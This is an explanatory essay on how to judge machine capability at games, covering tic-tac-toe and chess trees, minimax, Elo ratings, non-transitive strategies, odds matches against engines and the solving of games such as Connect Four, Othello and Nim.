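# How hard a task is for a machine: what tic-tac-toe and chess show about judging AI capability

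## Two games and the question they raise

Tic-tac-toe, also known as noughts and crosses, and chess are board games for two players who take turns, see the whole board and use no dice or cards. Both have served as test cases for machines since the early days of electronic computing. In 1952 Sandy Douglas wrote a program for EDSAC, a computer at the University of Cambridge, that could play tic-tac-toe without error. In the 1970s students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a machine that could do the same, almost entirely out of Tinkertoy, a wooden construction toy. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, and nobody has worked out what perfect chess would look like.

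What does a machine's perfect play at tic-tac-toe show about its chess, and what does good chess show about its tic-tac-toe? A person who plays good chess can learn tic-tac-toe in a minute, but Deep Blue could play neither tic-tac-toe nor draughts (checkers), because its builders had programmed it to play only chess. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes why people wrongly expect such a machine to play other games. They see it perform a task and credit it with the general competence of a person who can do the same.

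The guess can fail even within one game. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo exhibited a machine that played a single chess ending, king and rook against a lone king, and forced checkmate whatever its opponent did. The machine followed explicit rules for that ending alone, so a spectator who concluded that it could play a whole game would have been wrong.

Edgar Allan Poe made a different error about a chess "automaton" that toured Europe and America from 1770. He argued that because the device sometimes lost, it must conceal a human player. It did conceal one, but his argument was bad. The mathematician Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that Poe had assumed a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins now and then.

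Board size is a poor measure of how much harder chess is than tic-tac-toe, because choices multiply. A chessboard has 64 squares and a tic-tac-toe grid has 9, a ratio of about seven. The first player has twenty possible moves in chess and nine in tic-tac-toe, but each move allows many replies, and each reply allows many more. After three turns each, there are at most 60,480 different sequences of moves in tic-tac-toe and 119,060,324 in chess, according to the mathematician Sarah Hart (2023) in *The Maths of Board Games*. The ratio has grown from about two to about two thousand in six turns. Even the right ratio would not settle how hard each game is for a machine, since a short rule is enough to play some enormous games well, and some machines make mistakes in small ones.

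### The rules

Tic-tac-toe starts with an empty three-by-three grid. One player marks squares with X and the other with O, and by convention X goes first. Players take turns putting one mark in an empty square, where it stays for the rest of the game. The first player to get three of their own marks in a line wins. There are eight such lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. If the grid fills up and neither player has three in a line, the game is a draw.

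Chess has longer rules, and only their outline matters here. Under the international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), each side starts with sixteen pieces on an eight-by-eight board: a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. White moves first, and the players alternate. A piece captures an enemy piece by moving onto its square. Rooks move along rows and columns, bishops along diagonals, and the queen along all of these, as far as the way is clear. The knight moves to one of the nearest squares that are not on its own row, column or diagonal. The king moves one square in any direction. Pawns move straight ahead, capture diagonally, and turn into a stronger piece when they reach the far side.

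The aim of chess is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. If a player has no legal move but their king is not under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate. A game is also drawn if the players agree to a draw or if neither side could ever give checkmate.

### Positions, trees and minimax

A position is an arrangement of the board together with whose turn it is. In chess, two boards that look the same can be different positions, so Shannon's definition also includes whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling, a move that uses both king and rook), what the last move was (which affects one special pawn capture), and the number of moves since the last pawn move or capture (which affects a rule on draws).

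A ply is one turn by one player. Chess players count a turn by White and a turn by Black as one move, so a forty-move game lasts eighty plies. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position, and Shannon put it at about 30 for chess. The game tree is the set of all sequences of moves that can follow from a starting position.

A late tic-tac-toe position has a game tree small enough to write out. In the position below, it is X's turn and the digits mark empty squares.

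| X | O | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O | 6 |
| O | X | X |

X cannot win on this move, but O threatens to complete a diagonal by taking square 3. X has three possible moves, and O has two replies to each. If O has not won by then, X fills the last square. That makes six possible games, scored here from X's side as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| X takes | O replies | X's last move | Result for X |
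|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | +1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | none, O has won | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | none, O has won | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Eight positions in this tree still have moves to make, and they offer thirteen moves between them, so the branching factor is about 1.6.

Minimax works back from finished games to find the move with the best result against the best replies. X has no choice on the last move, so the analysis starts with O, who wants the lowest number. If X takes 3, O loses by taking 4 and draws by taking 6, so O takes 6 and X's move is worth 0. If X takes 4 or 6, O wins by taking 3, so each of those moves is worth −1. X wants the highest number and therefore takes 3, which makes the game a draw with best play.

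Minimax does not account for how likely the opponent is to make a mistake. It gives squares 4 and 6 the same value, even though against an opponent who replied at random, X would win half the time after taking 6 and never after taking 4. Minimax finds perfect play, which always keeps the best result obtainable from the position, however well the opponent responds. Applying it to the empty grid shows that tic-tac-toe is a draw.

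Chess is no different in principle. Shannon noted that because chess has no element of chance and both players can see the whole position, every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with correct play. He imagined two players of unlimited intellect who draw for colours, look at the pieces for a moment, and then either agree a draw or see one of them resign. Such players would find chess no more interesting than an adult finds tic-tac-toe. The two games differ in how much computation it takes to find the answer, and Shannon calculated that working chess through to the end was far beyond any computer.

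A machine can still use minimax if it stops searching early and uses estimates in place of final results. Estimates usually start with a count of the pieces on each side, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine positions to score. Black's best replies leave White's moves with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first. The arithmetic is the same as in the tic-tac-toe example, but the quality of the choice now depends on how accurate the estimates are.

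### Ratings and players

Since nobody can check most chess moves against perfect play, the usual measure of a chess player is results against other players. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, turns those results into a number. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

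When a player rated 2000 meets one rated 1800, D is 200 and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. The stronger player should therefore average 1/1.316, or about 0.76 points a game, and the weaker one 0.24. Over a hundred games, 76 points could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, and the rating does not distinguish between the two.

FIDE uses printed tables, and an older note in its handbook, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to them. The current rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) give 0.76 for a gap of 200 points, the same as the formula, and 0.92 for a gap of 400 points, where the formula gives 0.91.

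Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players linked by games, either directly or through other opponents. An 1800 rating on a chess website need not indicate the same strength as an 1800 rating from FIDE. Ratings also do not measure how far a player is from perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, ratings soon reach a ceiling, because two players who make no errors draw every game and end up with equal ratings, however clever either is.

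The comparison involves four kinds of machine player. An exhaustive search follows every line of play to the end of the game, as in the worked example. A chess engine is a program built only to play chess, usually by searching some way ahead and scoring the positions where it stops. A trained network chooses or scores moves using a large set of numbers adjusted during training, often over millions of games. A language model is a general-purpose AI system trained mainly on text, and here it must choose its moves without an engine's help.

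### What "hard" can mean

Hart asks why chess has grandmasters and noughts and crosses has none. Both are games of pure skill, so luck doesn't explain the difference. The obvious answer is that chess is harder, but "harder" can mean at least three different things.

Calling a game hard may mean that it contains many possibilities. Hart uses this meaning to rank games by the size of their trees, which puts draughts below chess and chess below Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory. Difficulty in this sense depends only on the rules, so it would be the same if no machine had ever played.

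A second meaning is that the best known method needs a great deal of computation. The two meanings often apply to the same task, but the game of Nim shows that one can apply without the other. Nim players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Ten piles of up to 99 matches each can be arranged in 10^20 ways, far too many to list in a table. But Shannon describes a rule that quickly shows who can win from any of these positions. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win. Large games of Nim were hard in this second sense until someone found the rule, so how much computation a task seems to need depends partly on which methods people have discovered.

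"Hard" may also mean that a given system often fails. This depends on the machine and the conditions, and can't be determined from the size of the game or the amount of computation the best method needs. In Connect Four, players drop counters into a vertical grid and try to line up four. Its result under perfect play has been known since 1988, and an ordinary program can now play it perfectly. Yet in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested three leading language models that were close to perfect at tic-tac-toe, and none of them won a single game of Connect Four against a search program that itself makes mistakes. This kind of difficulty can also disappear when a new machine is built. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 ended computers' long run of losses to world chess champions, although the size of the game tree of chess had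 not changed.

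## Deciding what counts as success

For a program, "playing chess" can mean several things, such as making only legal moves or beating the world champion, and some are far harder than others. The table lists six standards, starting with the easiest.

| Standard | In tic-tac-toe | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Make only legal moves | Mark an empty square | Follow the rules for six kinds of piece and never leave the king open to capture |
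| Beat a random player | Win most games and draw the rest | Win almost every game, which requires knowing how to force checkmate |
| Beat a club player | A draw is the best result if the opponent knows the game | Many programs do |
| Beat the world champion | Again, a draw is the best result | Deep Blue did in 1997, and a program on a laptop now could |
| Play perfectly | Never lose, and win whenever the opponent allows it | Nobody knows whether any program does |
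| Prove the result | Minimax proves a draw | Nobody has |

In tic-tac-toe, the higher standards of success are nearly the same. An adult who knows the game does not lose, so even a champion or a perfect player can only draw against that adult. A single minimax calculation finds perfect play and proves that it is perfect. The standards still differ slightly, because a machine can draw with several careful opponents and still make a mistake in a line of play that none of them tried.

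In chess, the standards differ greatly in difficulty, and even meeting the first takes work. In the Global Chess Challenge 2025, 58 teams made 3,174 submissions. According to AIcrowd's *Challenge Summary & Winner Announcement*, early entries were aimed mainly at reliability and correct output, and later ones became more competitive. Average centipawn loss measures, in hundredths of a pawn, how much a player's moves give away compared with an engine's choices. The best figure fell from about 70 to 19.4 over the contest, while the win rate rose from 0% to 97%.

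Elo ratings show how far apart stronger chess players are. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, compares an amateur rated about 1100 on FIDE's scale with a master at 2200, the top player Magnus Carlsen at 2853 and the engine Stockfish 14 at an estimated 3549. By titotal's calculation, the amateur has about a 1 in 500 chance of beating the master, 1 in 24,000 of beating Carlsen and 1 in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish. The Elo formula gives only rough estimates for gaps this wide, but the order of difficulty is clear.

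Even world champions don't play perfectly. In round nine of the 2026 title match, the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, and his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, both made mistakes. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026), both players were short of time, and Gukesh was close to losing until Sindarov blundered on move 32. They agreed to a draw on move 41.

Perfect play and proof are also separate achievements in chess. Some engine might already play perfectly from the starting position without anyone being able to show it. Playing more games wouldn't prove it, because each game tests only one line of play and a proof has to deal with every reply the opponent could make.

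### Room for skill

A game's room for skill is the difference in playing strength between random play and perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, an adult can learn to play perfectly with a little practice, and more ability then brings no benefit.

In chess, further ability keeps improving results. With the ratings above, the Elo formula gives the master an expected score of 0.998 against the amateur, Carlsen 0.98 against the master, and Stockfish 0.98 against Carlsen. The last figure is the least certain, because engines are rated mostly on games against other engines.

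The top chess engines still differ in strength. The chess news site Chessdom gives the final table of one league of top engines, in which Stockfish came first with 35 points and Berserk came eighth with 21. Organisers of such events usually start the games from openings that favour one side, because the best engines would otherwise draw most of them. The table therefore shows how the engines compare with each other, but not how much better an engine could play.

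Perfect play in chess is unknown, so the distance from random play to the best engine is only a minimum for the game's room for skill. In Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, the room for skill grows with the size of the board. A game with a lot of room for skill can still be quick to master. In a big game of Nim, a beginner can go from random to perfect play in one lesson by learning the binary rule.

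### Why one score is not enough

Room for skill treats strength as a single scale, but players can't always be ranked in order. Suppose A averages 0.76 points a game against B, B averages 0.76 against C, and C averages 0.76 against A. From the first two results, the Elo formula would put A 400 points above C and predict that A averages 0.91 against C, but A actually averages 0.24. If all three play each other equally often, they end up with equal ratings, and the formula wrongly predicts 0.5 for every pairing. Game theorists call such a cycle non-transitive, and the familiar example is rock-paper-scissors.

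Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, investigated how common cycles are among strategies at different levels of strength. A strategy here is a complete plan that fixes a move for every position the player might face. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies that differ in behaviour, because a plan has to cover every choice the opponent could make. Nobody could compare them all, so the researchers took a sample.

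The researchers generated 2,000 strategies for each of eight board games. Most used minimax search to a fixed depth of up to nine plies and moved at random where the search could not reach the end of the game. Some of these searched for ways to lose, so that the sample would include very bad play. The rest used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many continuations instead of examining all of them, with 10, 100 or 1,000 samples. Every strategy played every other one twice, once moving first and once second. The researchers then removed duplicates, which left about 1,000 strategies in a typical game.

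To separate strength from cycles, they looked for a mixture of strategies that no single strategy in the sample could beat on average. The strategies in that mixture formed the first cluster. They removed those strategies, found another such mixture among the rest, and repeated the process until none were left. Earlier clusters are stronger overall, and a large cluster contains many strategies that counter one another. Rock-paper-scissors gives one cluster of three. A game whose strategies fall into a strict order gives a series of one-member clusters.

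In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and small versions of Go, Hex and the maze game Quoridor, the clusters were small at the bottom, largest in the middle and small again at the top. Drawn as a solid shape, this looks like a spinning top. A ninth set of results, from 900 programs that played the computer game StarCraft II, had the same shape. Those programs came from a training process that kept producing new programs to beat the old ones, which may partly explain the shape. The researchers did not sample chess. They also acknowledge that their choice of mixture can make the top clusters larger than necessary.

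The same paper shows mathematically that even tic-tac-toe has long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. While either player can still win, each uses their early moves as a code to signal which plan they are following. Both players then look up which plan is supposed to beat the other and play to produce that result. In tic-tac-toe the code can distinguish 47 plans, so the cycle has at least 47 strategies. In full-sized Go it has at least 2^1000. These strategies are weak and peculiar, and no person would adopt them. When the researchers allowed only strategies that search ahead with minimax, the guaranteed length of the cycle in tic-tac-toe fell rapidly as the search became deeper.

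Cycles also affect how machines improve. In simulated training, Czarnecki and colleagues kept a group of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same strategies, but large enough groups reached the strongest ones in almost all the experiments. A machine that beats its previous version may therefore have found a counter to it without getting better against other opponents.

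Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games, using databases with over a billion records. They sorted players into rating bands, treated each band as a strategy, and calculated how each band scored against every other, averaging over both colours. Cycles of three bands were most common at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700 on the two websites that supplied the games, and rarer above and below that range.

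These cycles connect bands, not individual players, and each band mixes many styles of play. Where two bands had never met, the researchers used the Elo prediction, which cannot create a cycle, so a lack of games may partly explain why cycles are rarer at very high and very low ratings. The study still suggests that ratings predict results least well in the middle of the scale, where most players are, so a machine that beats one 1500-rated player could lose to another.

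### Which game does the world resemble?

If an activity outside games leaves little room for skill, an agent far more able than any human would gain little from its extra ability. People who debate the effects of advanced AI disagree about how many important activities are like this.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that greater ability helps less the further ahead one plans. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over short periods, but their lead shrinks as the forecast lengthens. Eventually the best forecast is close to the long-run average, which anyone can look up. Barak and Edelman expect the same of long-term strategy in companies and governments, where outcomes depend on many people whose behavior is hard to predict. They conclude that an AI would have a much larger advantage over humans as an engineer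 than as a chief executive.

Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

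The figures are weak evidence of a ceiling. They show who gets these jobs but don't measure how much better a company does under a more capable executive. The scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest to 0.85 at the largest, as one would expect if greater ability still helped. Some long plans also depend heavily on ability. A commenter on the essay cites the mathematician Richard Hamilton, whose outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman completed it.

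Limits on prediction don't always limit control, either. Nobody can forecast next year's rainfall, but a farmer can dig a reservoir. A reader makes a similar point in reply to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, arguing that a plan doesn't need a forecast if it works in any weather.

Hoel argues that an advantage in resources can outweigh one in intelligence. In his chess example, an ordinary player easily beats an opponent a hundred times more intelligent than a human because the opponent has only its king and pawns. He suggests that in StarCraft, a 30-second head start would probably let great human players win consistently. He also claims that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because small disturbances grow, information is scarce and sheer numbers count for more.

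The opposing argument starts from tic-tac-toe, which has so few positions and moves that more ability soon stops helping. Chess has more of both, so more ability keeps helping for much longer. The physical world offers vastly more possible actions than chess, so on this view humans are nowhere near the upper limit of ability, and even a small advantage could be decisive. Supporters add that people often notice in hindsight how badly they chose.

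Extra actions leave more room for skill only if some are much better than others and an able agent can tell which. A lottery with a million tickets offers a million choices but no room for skill, because nobody can tell which ticket will win. In many practical activities, large numbers of actions have nearly the same effect, so counting them overstates the real choice. Judging a choice by hindsight is also unfair, because it uses information that nobody had at the time.

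### Ability against material

Chess allows a direct test of Hoel's argument, because a strong player can give "odds" by starting without some of the pieces. titotal, an amateur, played Stockfish 14 at full strength on these terms and could beat it when it was missing enough material. Without its queen, Stockfish lost about 90% of the games. Without its two bishops, it won about half. It was far harder to beat when it was missing only a rook. titotal lost about 20 of those games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before the first win.

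How much is enough depends on how the machine chooses its moves. Stockfish searches for the move that does best against the best replies. The worked tic-tac-toe example showed that this is a poor guide to which losing move will trouble a weaker opponent.

Developers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines search with a trained network, to play with a handicap. A forum post in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) describes these versions as maximising the chance of a win or draw against a human of about the level the handicap implies. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that, in handicap games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension.

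The results differ sharply from titotal's, in which an amateur beat Stockfish nine times out of ten when it started without its queen. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, lost a blitz match 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight, and another 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew a still faster match in which Leela had no queen, according to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Kaufman, who runs these programs on his home computers, estimates that a person needs almost the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to score evenly against the queenless version in blitz.

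How much time the players have also matters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and their ratings averaged 2166. Leela, moving at blitz speed, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. In blitz, the same program had won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters whose ratings averaged 2714. Kaufman puts the difference between the two performances at about 600 rating points.

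A material advantage is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to a player near International Master level and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. So we can't weigh resources against ability as if they were independent.

These experiments support Hoel's claim that some positions are hopeless for any player. They do not show that people would have such a decisive advantage in a conflict outside chess, and titotal admits that the games offer little insight into what would be equivalent to a queen there. Secret information, new technology and people switching sides could help the more capable party, but a large enough advantage in resources could still decide the outcome.

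### Chance

Most activities, unlike tic-tac-toe and chess, involve some luck. Suppose a coin toss decided half of all chess games, whatever happened on the board. The best player in the world could then average at most 0.75 points a game against a beginner, the score the Elo formula gives for a rating gap of about 190 points. Measured by single games, most of the room for skill would disappear. But over a hundred games, the best player would still almost certainly come out ahead.

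Repeating a contest reveals a small advantage only if one exists. If nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next year better than the long-run average, asking the question a thousand times will not reveal a better forecaster. Some contests, such as a war, may also happen only once, so luck cannot even out.

The world as a whole does not resemble either tic-tac-toe or chess. Greater ability can help a lot in designing a part that engineers can test many times a day, but very little in making a single bet on an unpredictable event. It is therefore more useful to ask how much greater ability can improve results on a particular task, under particular conditions.

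### Stating a criterion

A claim that a machine succeeds at a game should specify the opponent, the conditions, the score and the number of trials. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) is a good example. Kaufman offered $300 to the first eligible titled player to win more games than they lost against a version of Leela that gave up its queen in return for the opponent's knight. The player had to do this over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela always had White. Players had three minutes each, or a listed equivalent, and could not use an engine.

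Small changes to these terms affected the results. After 300 games Leela had scored over 86% against strong players, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Leela performed over a hundred rating points worse at the slower speed, although the players had also gained experience by then. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14, after losing overall on his first day. Players had found draws fairly easy, and for the next challenge Kaufman required at least ten wins as well as a positive score.

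A claim of success should also state the number of attempts. titotal beat Stockfish with an extra rook, but it took about 50 games. A short match between close rivals is also weak evidence about which is stronger. The 2026 world championship lasts 14 games, according to Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026). If two equal players drew half their games and were equally likely to win each of the others, one of them would finish ahead in about 85% of 14-game matches.

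A suitable criterion for tic-tac-toe is that the machine never loses, whether it moves first or second and whatever its opponent plays. If the machine always makes the same move in the same position, a computer can determine whether it meets this criterion by checking every line of play. If its moves vary, testers need to try each line repeatedly.

A criterion for chess might require a machine to score at least 50 points in 100 games against players whom FIDE rates between 1800 and 2000. The machine would play White in half the games and have no outside help. Each side would get 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and an illegal move would count as a loss. Even over 100 games, a score of 55 would not show that the machine was stronger than its opponents, because an equally strong machine would score between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time if there were no draws.

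## Counting the possibilities and looking for shortcuts

A computer can check every line of play in tic-tac-toe because there are few enough to list. Chess has so many that people can only estimate the number.

### Counting tic-tac-toe

Each of the nine squares can be empty, hold an X or hold an O, so the grid has 3^9 = 19,683 possible arrangements. Most of them cannot arise in a game, because the players alternate and there must be either as many Xs as Os or one more X. Only 6,046 arrangements meet that condition.

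Some of those are still impossible, because they require play to continue after a win. For example, there are 1,680 ways to place three Xs and three Os. In 160 of them, X has three in a line (eight lines, times 20 ways to place the Os), which is impossible because the game would have ended before O made a third mark. Removing all 568 such cases leaves 5,478 legal positions.

Many of these are the same position rotated or reflected. The nine opening moves, for instance, are of three kinds: a corner, the middle of a side, or the centre. Most positions come in eight versions, but some have fewer because they look the same after a rotation or reflection. There are therefore 765 essentially different positions, a little more than an eighth of 5,478.

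There are far more games than positions. With nine choices for the first mark, eight for the second and so on, the grid can fill up in 9! = 362,880 orders. But some games end before the grid is full. In the shortest, X completes a line with the fifth mark. There are eight lines, six orders in which X can fill each, and 30 ways for O to place two marks elsewhere, which makes 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440 games. The 362,880 orders include each of these games 24 times, once for every order of filling the last four squares. Counting every game once gives 255,168.

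Games outnumber positions because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. In chess, after five moves by each side, there are 69,352,859,712,417 possible sequences of moves but only 85,375,278,064 positions, or about 800 sequences for each position. A program that stores its results can therefore avoid much repeated work.

### Estimating the size of chess

The usual estimate of the number of complete games is b^d, where b is the branching factor and d is the number of plies in a typical game. If every position offered b moves, there would be b sequences after one ply, b × b after two, and b^d after d.

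In tic-tac-toe, setting b to 4 and d to 9 gives 262,144, close to the true number. Setting b to 5, the average of the whole numbers from 1 to 9, gives 1,953,125, more than seven times the true number. Small errors in b matter because the formula raises b to the power d.

For chess, Shannon's branching factor of 30 gives 900 combinations of a move and a reply, which he rounded up to 10^3. Forty such pairs of moves give (10^3)^40 = 10^120 games. He wrote that a machine examining a million games per second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, but dividing 10^120 by that rate gives more than 10^106 years. The computer scientist Victor Allis later used a branching factor of 35 and got 10^123 for games of the same length. Without Shannon's rounding, raising the branching factor from 30 to 35 multiplies the result by more than 200,000.

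Shannon also considered a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every position. He estimated its size by counting the ways to place the 32 starting pieces on 64 squares:

64! / (32! × (8!)^2 × (2!)^6) ≈ 10^43.

There are 64!/32! ways to place 32 distinguishable pieces on the board. The other factors correct for each side's eight identical pawns and its pairs of identical rooks, knights and bishops. The count includes impossible positions, such as those with pawns on the first row, and leaves out every position that follows a capture.

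*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) describes a better estimate, made in 2021. John Tromp defined a numbered set of 8.7 × 10^45 candidate positions that was certain to include every legal one, then drew two million at random. With help from Peter Österlund and others, he determined whether each was legal by finding either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does. About 5.5% of the sample was legal, which gives an estimate of 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, with a margin of error of about 0.6%.

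The method depends on a narrow set of candidates. Allowing any piece, or none, on every square gives about 2 × 10^71 arrangements, and a sample of two million of them would almost certainly contain no legal position.

### What it means to solve a game

A game is solved when someone has established its result under perfect play, but solutions differ in what else they provide. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result from the starting position. A weak solution also gives a strategy that secures this result against any opponent. A strong solution gives the result and the best move for every legal position.

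A machine with a weak solution may still fall short of perfect play. If a game is a draw, a strategy that guarantees a draw counts as a weak solution, even if it misses a win after the opponent blunders. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, proposes a standard between weak and strong that requires the best move only in positions that can arise while the machine keeps playing its chosen best moves. For Connect Four, this cuts the number of positions by a factor of 9,074, although the experiment relied on an existing strong solution to pick the moves.

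The table compares six games. The numbers of complete games are rough estimates, except for the tic-tac-toe figure, and most of the estimates come from *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2024). The fourth column gives the time needed to list every legal position at a billion per second.

| Game | Legal positions | Complete games | Time to list positions | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
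| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 255,168 | 5.5 microseconds | Strongly; long known to be a draw |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | 10^21 | 76 minutes | Weakly in 1988, strongly in 1995; first player wins |
| Checkers | about 10^20 | 10^31 | about 3,000 years | Weakly in 2007; a draw |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 10^58 | about 300 billion years | Weakly in 2023; a draw |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10^44 | 10^120 | 1.5 × 10^28 years | No |
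| Go | about 10^170 | 10^360 | 3 × 10^153 years | No, only on small boards such as 5 by 5 |

Listing positions is only part of the work, since a strong solution needs a result for each one. One of the largest strong solutions so far is for Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. According to *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023), this solution, computed on a Cray supercomputer in 2014, covered 3 × 10^15 positions. Just listing that many positions would take about 35 days at a billion per second.

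Storage can be less of an obstacle than the number of positions suggests. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a table that gives the result of every Connect Four position. It took 47 hours to produce on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory, and it occupies 89.6 GB, less than a sixth of a bit per position. This is possible because the program handles whole sets of positions at once, representing each set as a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the board. Positions with answers in common share parts of the diagram. Even so, adding one row to the board multiplies the number of positions by 36.

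### Proofs that skip most positions

Takizawa could solve Othello in less than 300 billion years because a weak solution can leave out most positions. The late tic-tac-toe position analysed earlier shows why. Once a search has found that X can secure a draw by taking square 3, it needs to find only one winning reply for O to each of X's other two moves. Taking square 3 wins for O in both cases, so the search can skip O's other replies. It then examines four of the six possible games and reaches the same answer as a full search.

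Programmers call this method alpha-beta search. To prove that one player can secure a result, the search has to examine only one good move at each of that player's turns, but every reply by the opponent. It therefore branches only on the opponent's turns, and if the program always tries the best move first, the number of positions falls from about b^d to about b^(d/2). For chess, that would reduce Allis's 10^123 to about 10^62. This is still more than the number of legal positions, so a practical search would also have to avoid analysing the same position twice.

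In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over the opposing discs they trap between their own. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, started with the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares, treating rotations and reflections as the same. Edax, a strong Othello program, evaluated each one for ten seconds, or longer where the result looked close. Takizawa then chose 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. Solving about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares confirmed all 2,587 predictions.

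The whole computation examined about 1.5 × 10^18 of an estimated 10^28 positions. A single machine examining a billion positions per second would take 48 years to do the same computation.

Researchers solved checkers by working from both ends of the game. They built tables of results for every position with up to ten pieces, then searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in the tables.

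### Large games with short solutions

In some games, a rule makes search unnecessary. In 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published the binary rule for Nim, which identifies both the winner and the winning move. One example starts with piles of 3, 4 and 5 matches.

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

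The twos column has an odd number of 1s, so the player about to move can win. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 is the winning move because it leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, which give every column an even number of 1s. The opponent's next move changes exactly one pile, so it makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make all the columns even again. An empty table also has only even columns, so the player who keeps restoring them takes the last match.

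Even for ten piles of up to 99 matches, the calculation needs only seven columns. A person with a pencil can do it in a few minutes, although the piles have about as many possible arrangements as checkers has positions.

The idea extends to other games in which both players always have the same moves available. Every position in such a game is equivalent to a Nim pile of some size, so a program can analyse separate parts of a position and combine the results. In Sprouts, one such game, players join dots with lines that may not cross and add a new dot on each line. Müller reports that researchers had solved Sprouts for up to 11 starting dots before a method based on Nim extended the solution to 44.

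A larger board can also make a game easier to win. Three in a row on a three-by-three grid is a draw, but adding a column gives the first player a simple win.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

X starts by taking 6. There are three cases:

- If O plays outside the middle row, X takes 7 and threatens to complete a line at both 5 and 8. O can block only one of them.
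- If O takes 5 or 8, X takes 7, and O has to block at the other end of the row. X then takes 2 and threatens both 10 and 12.
- If O takes 7, X takes 1 and threatens 11. O blocks there and threatens 3. X takes 3, which stops O's line and threatens both 2 and 9.

On the larger board, X wins with its fourth mark at the latest. That board has 3^12 = 531,441 fillings, 27 times as many as the smaller one, yet the proof that X wins fits in a few lines. The proof that the smaller game is a draw has to cover every attempt by either player to win.

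Hex shows that people can know who should win a game without knowing how. The players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so the game cannot end in a draw and one player must have a winning strategy.

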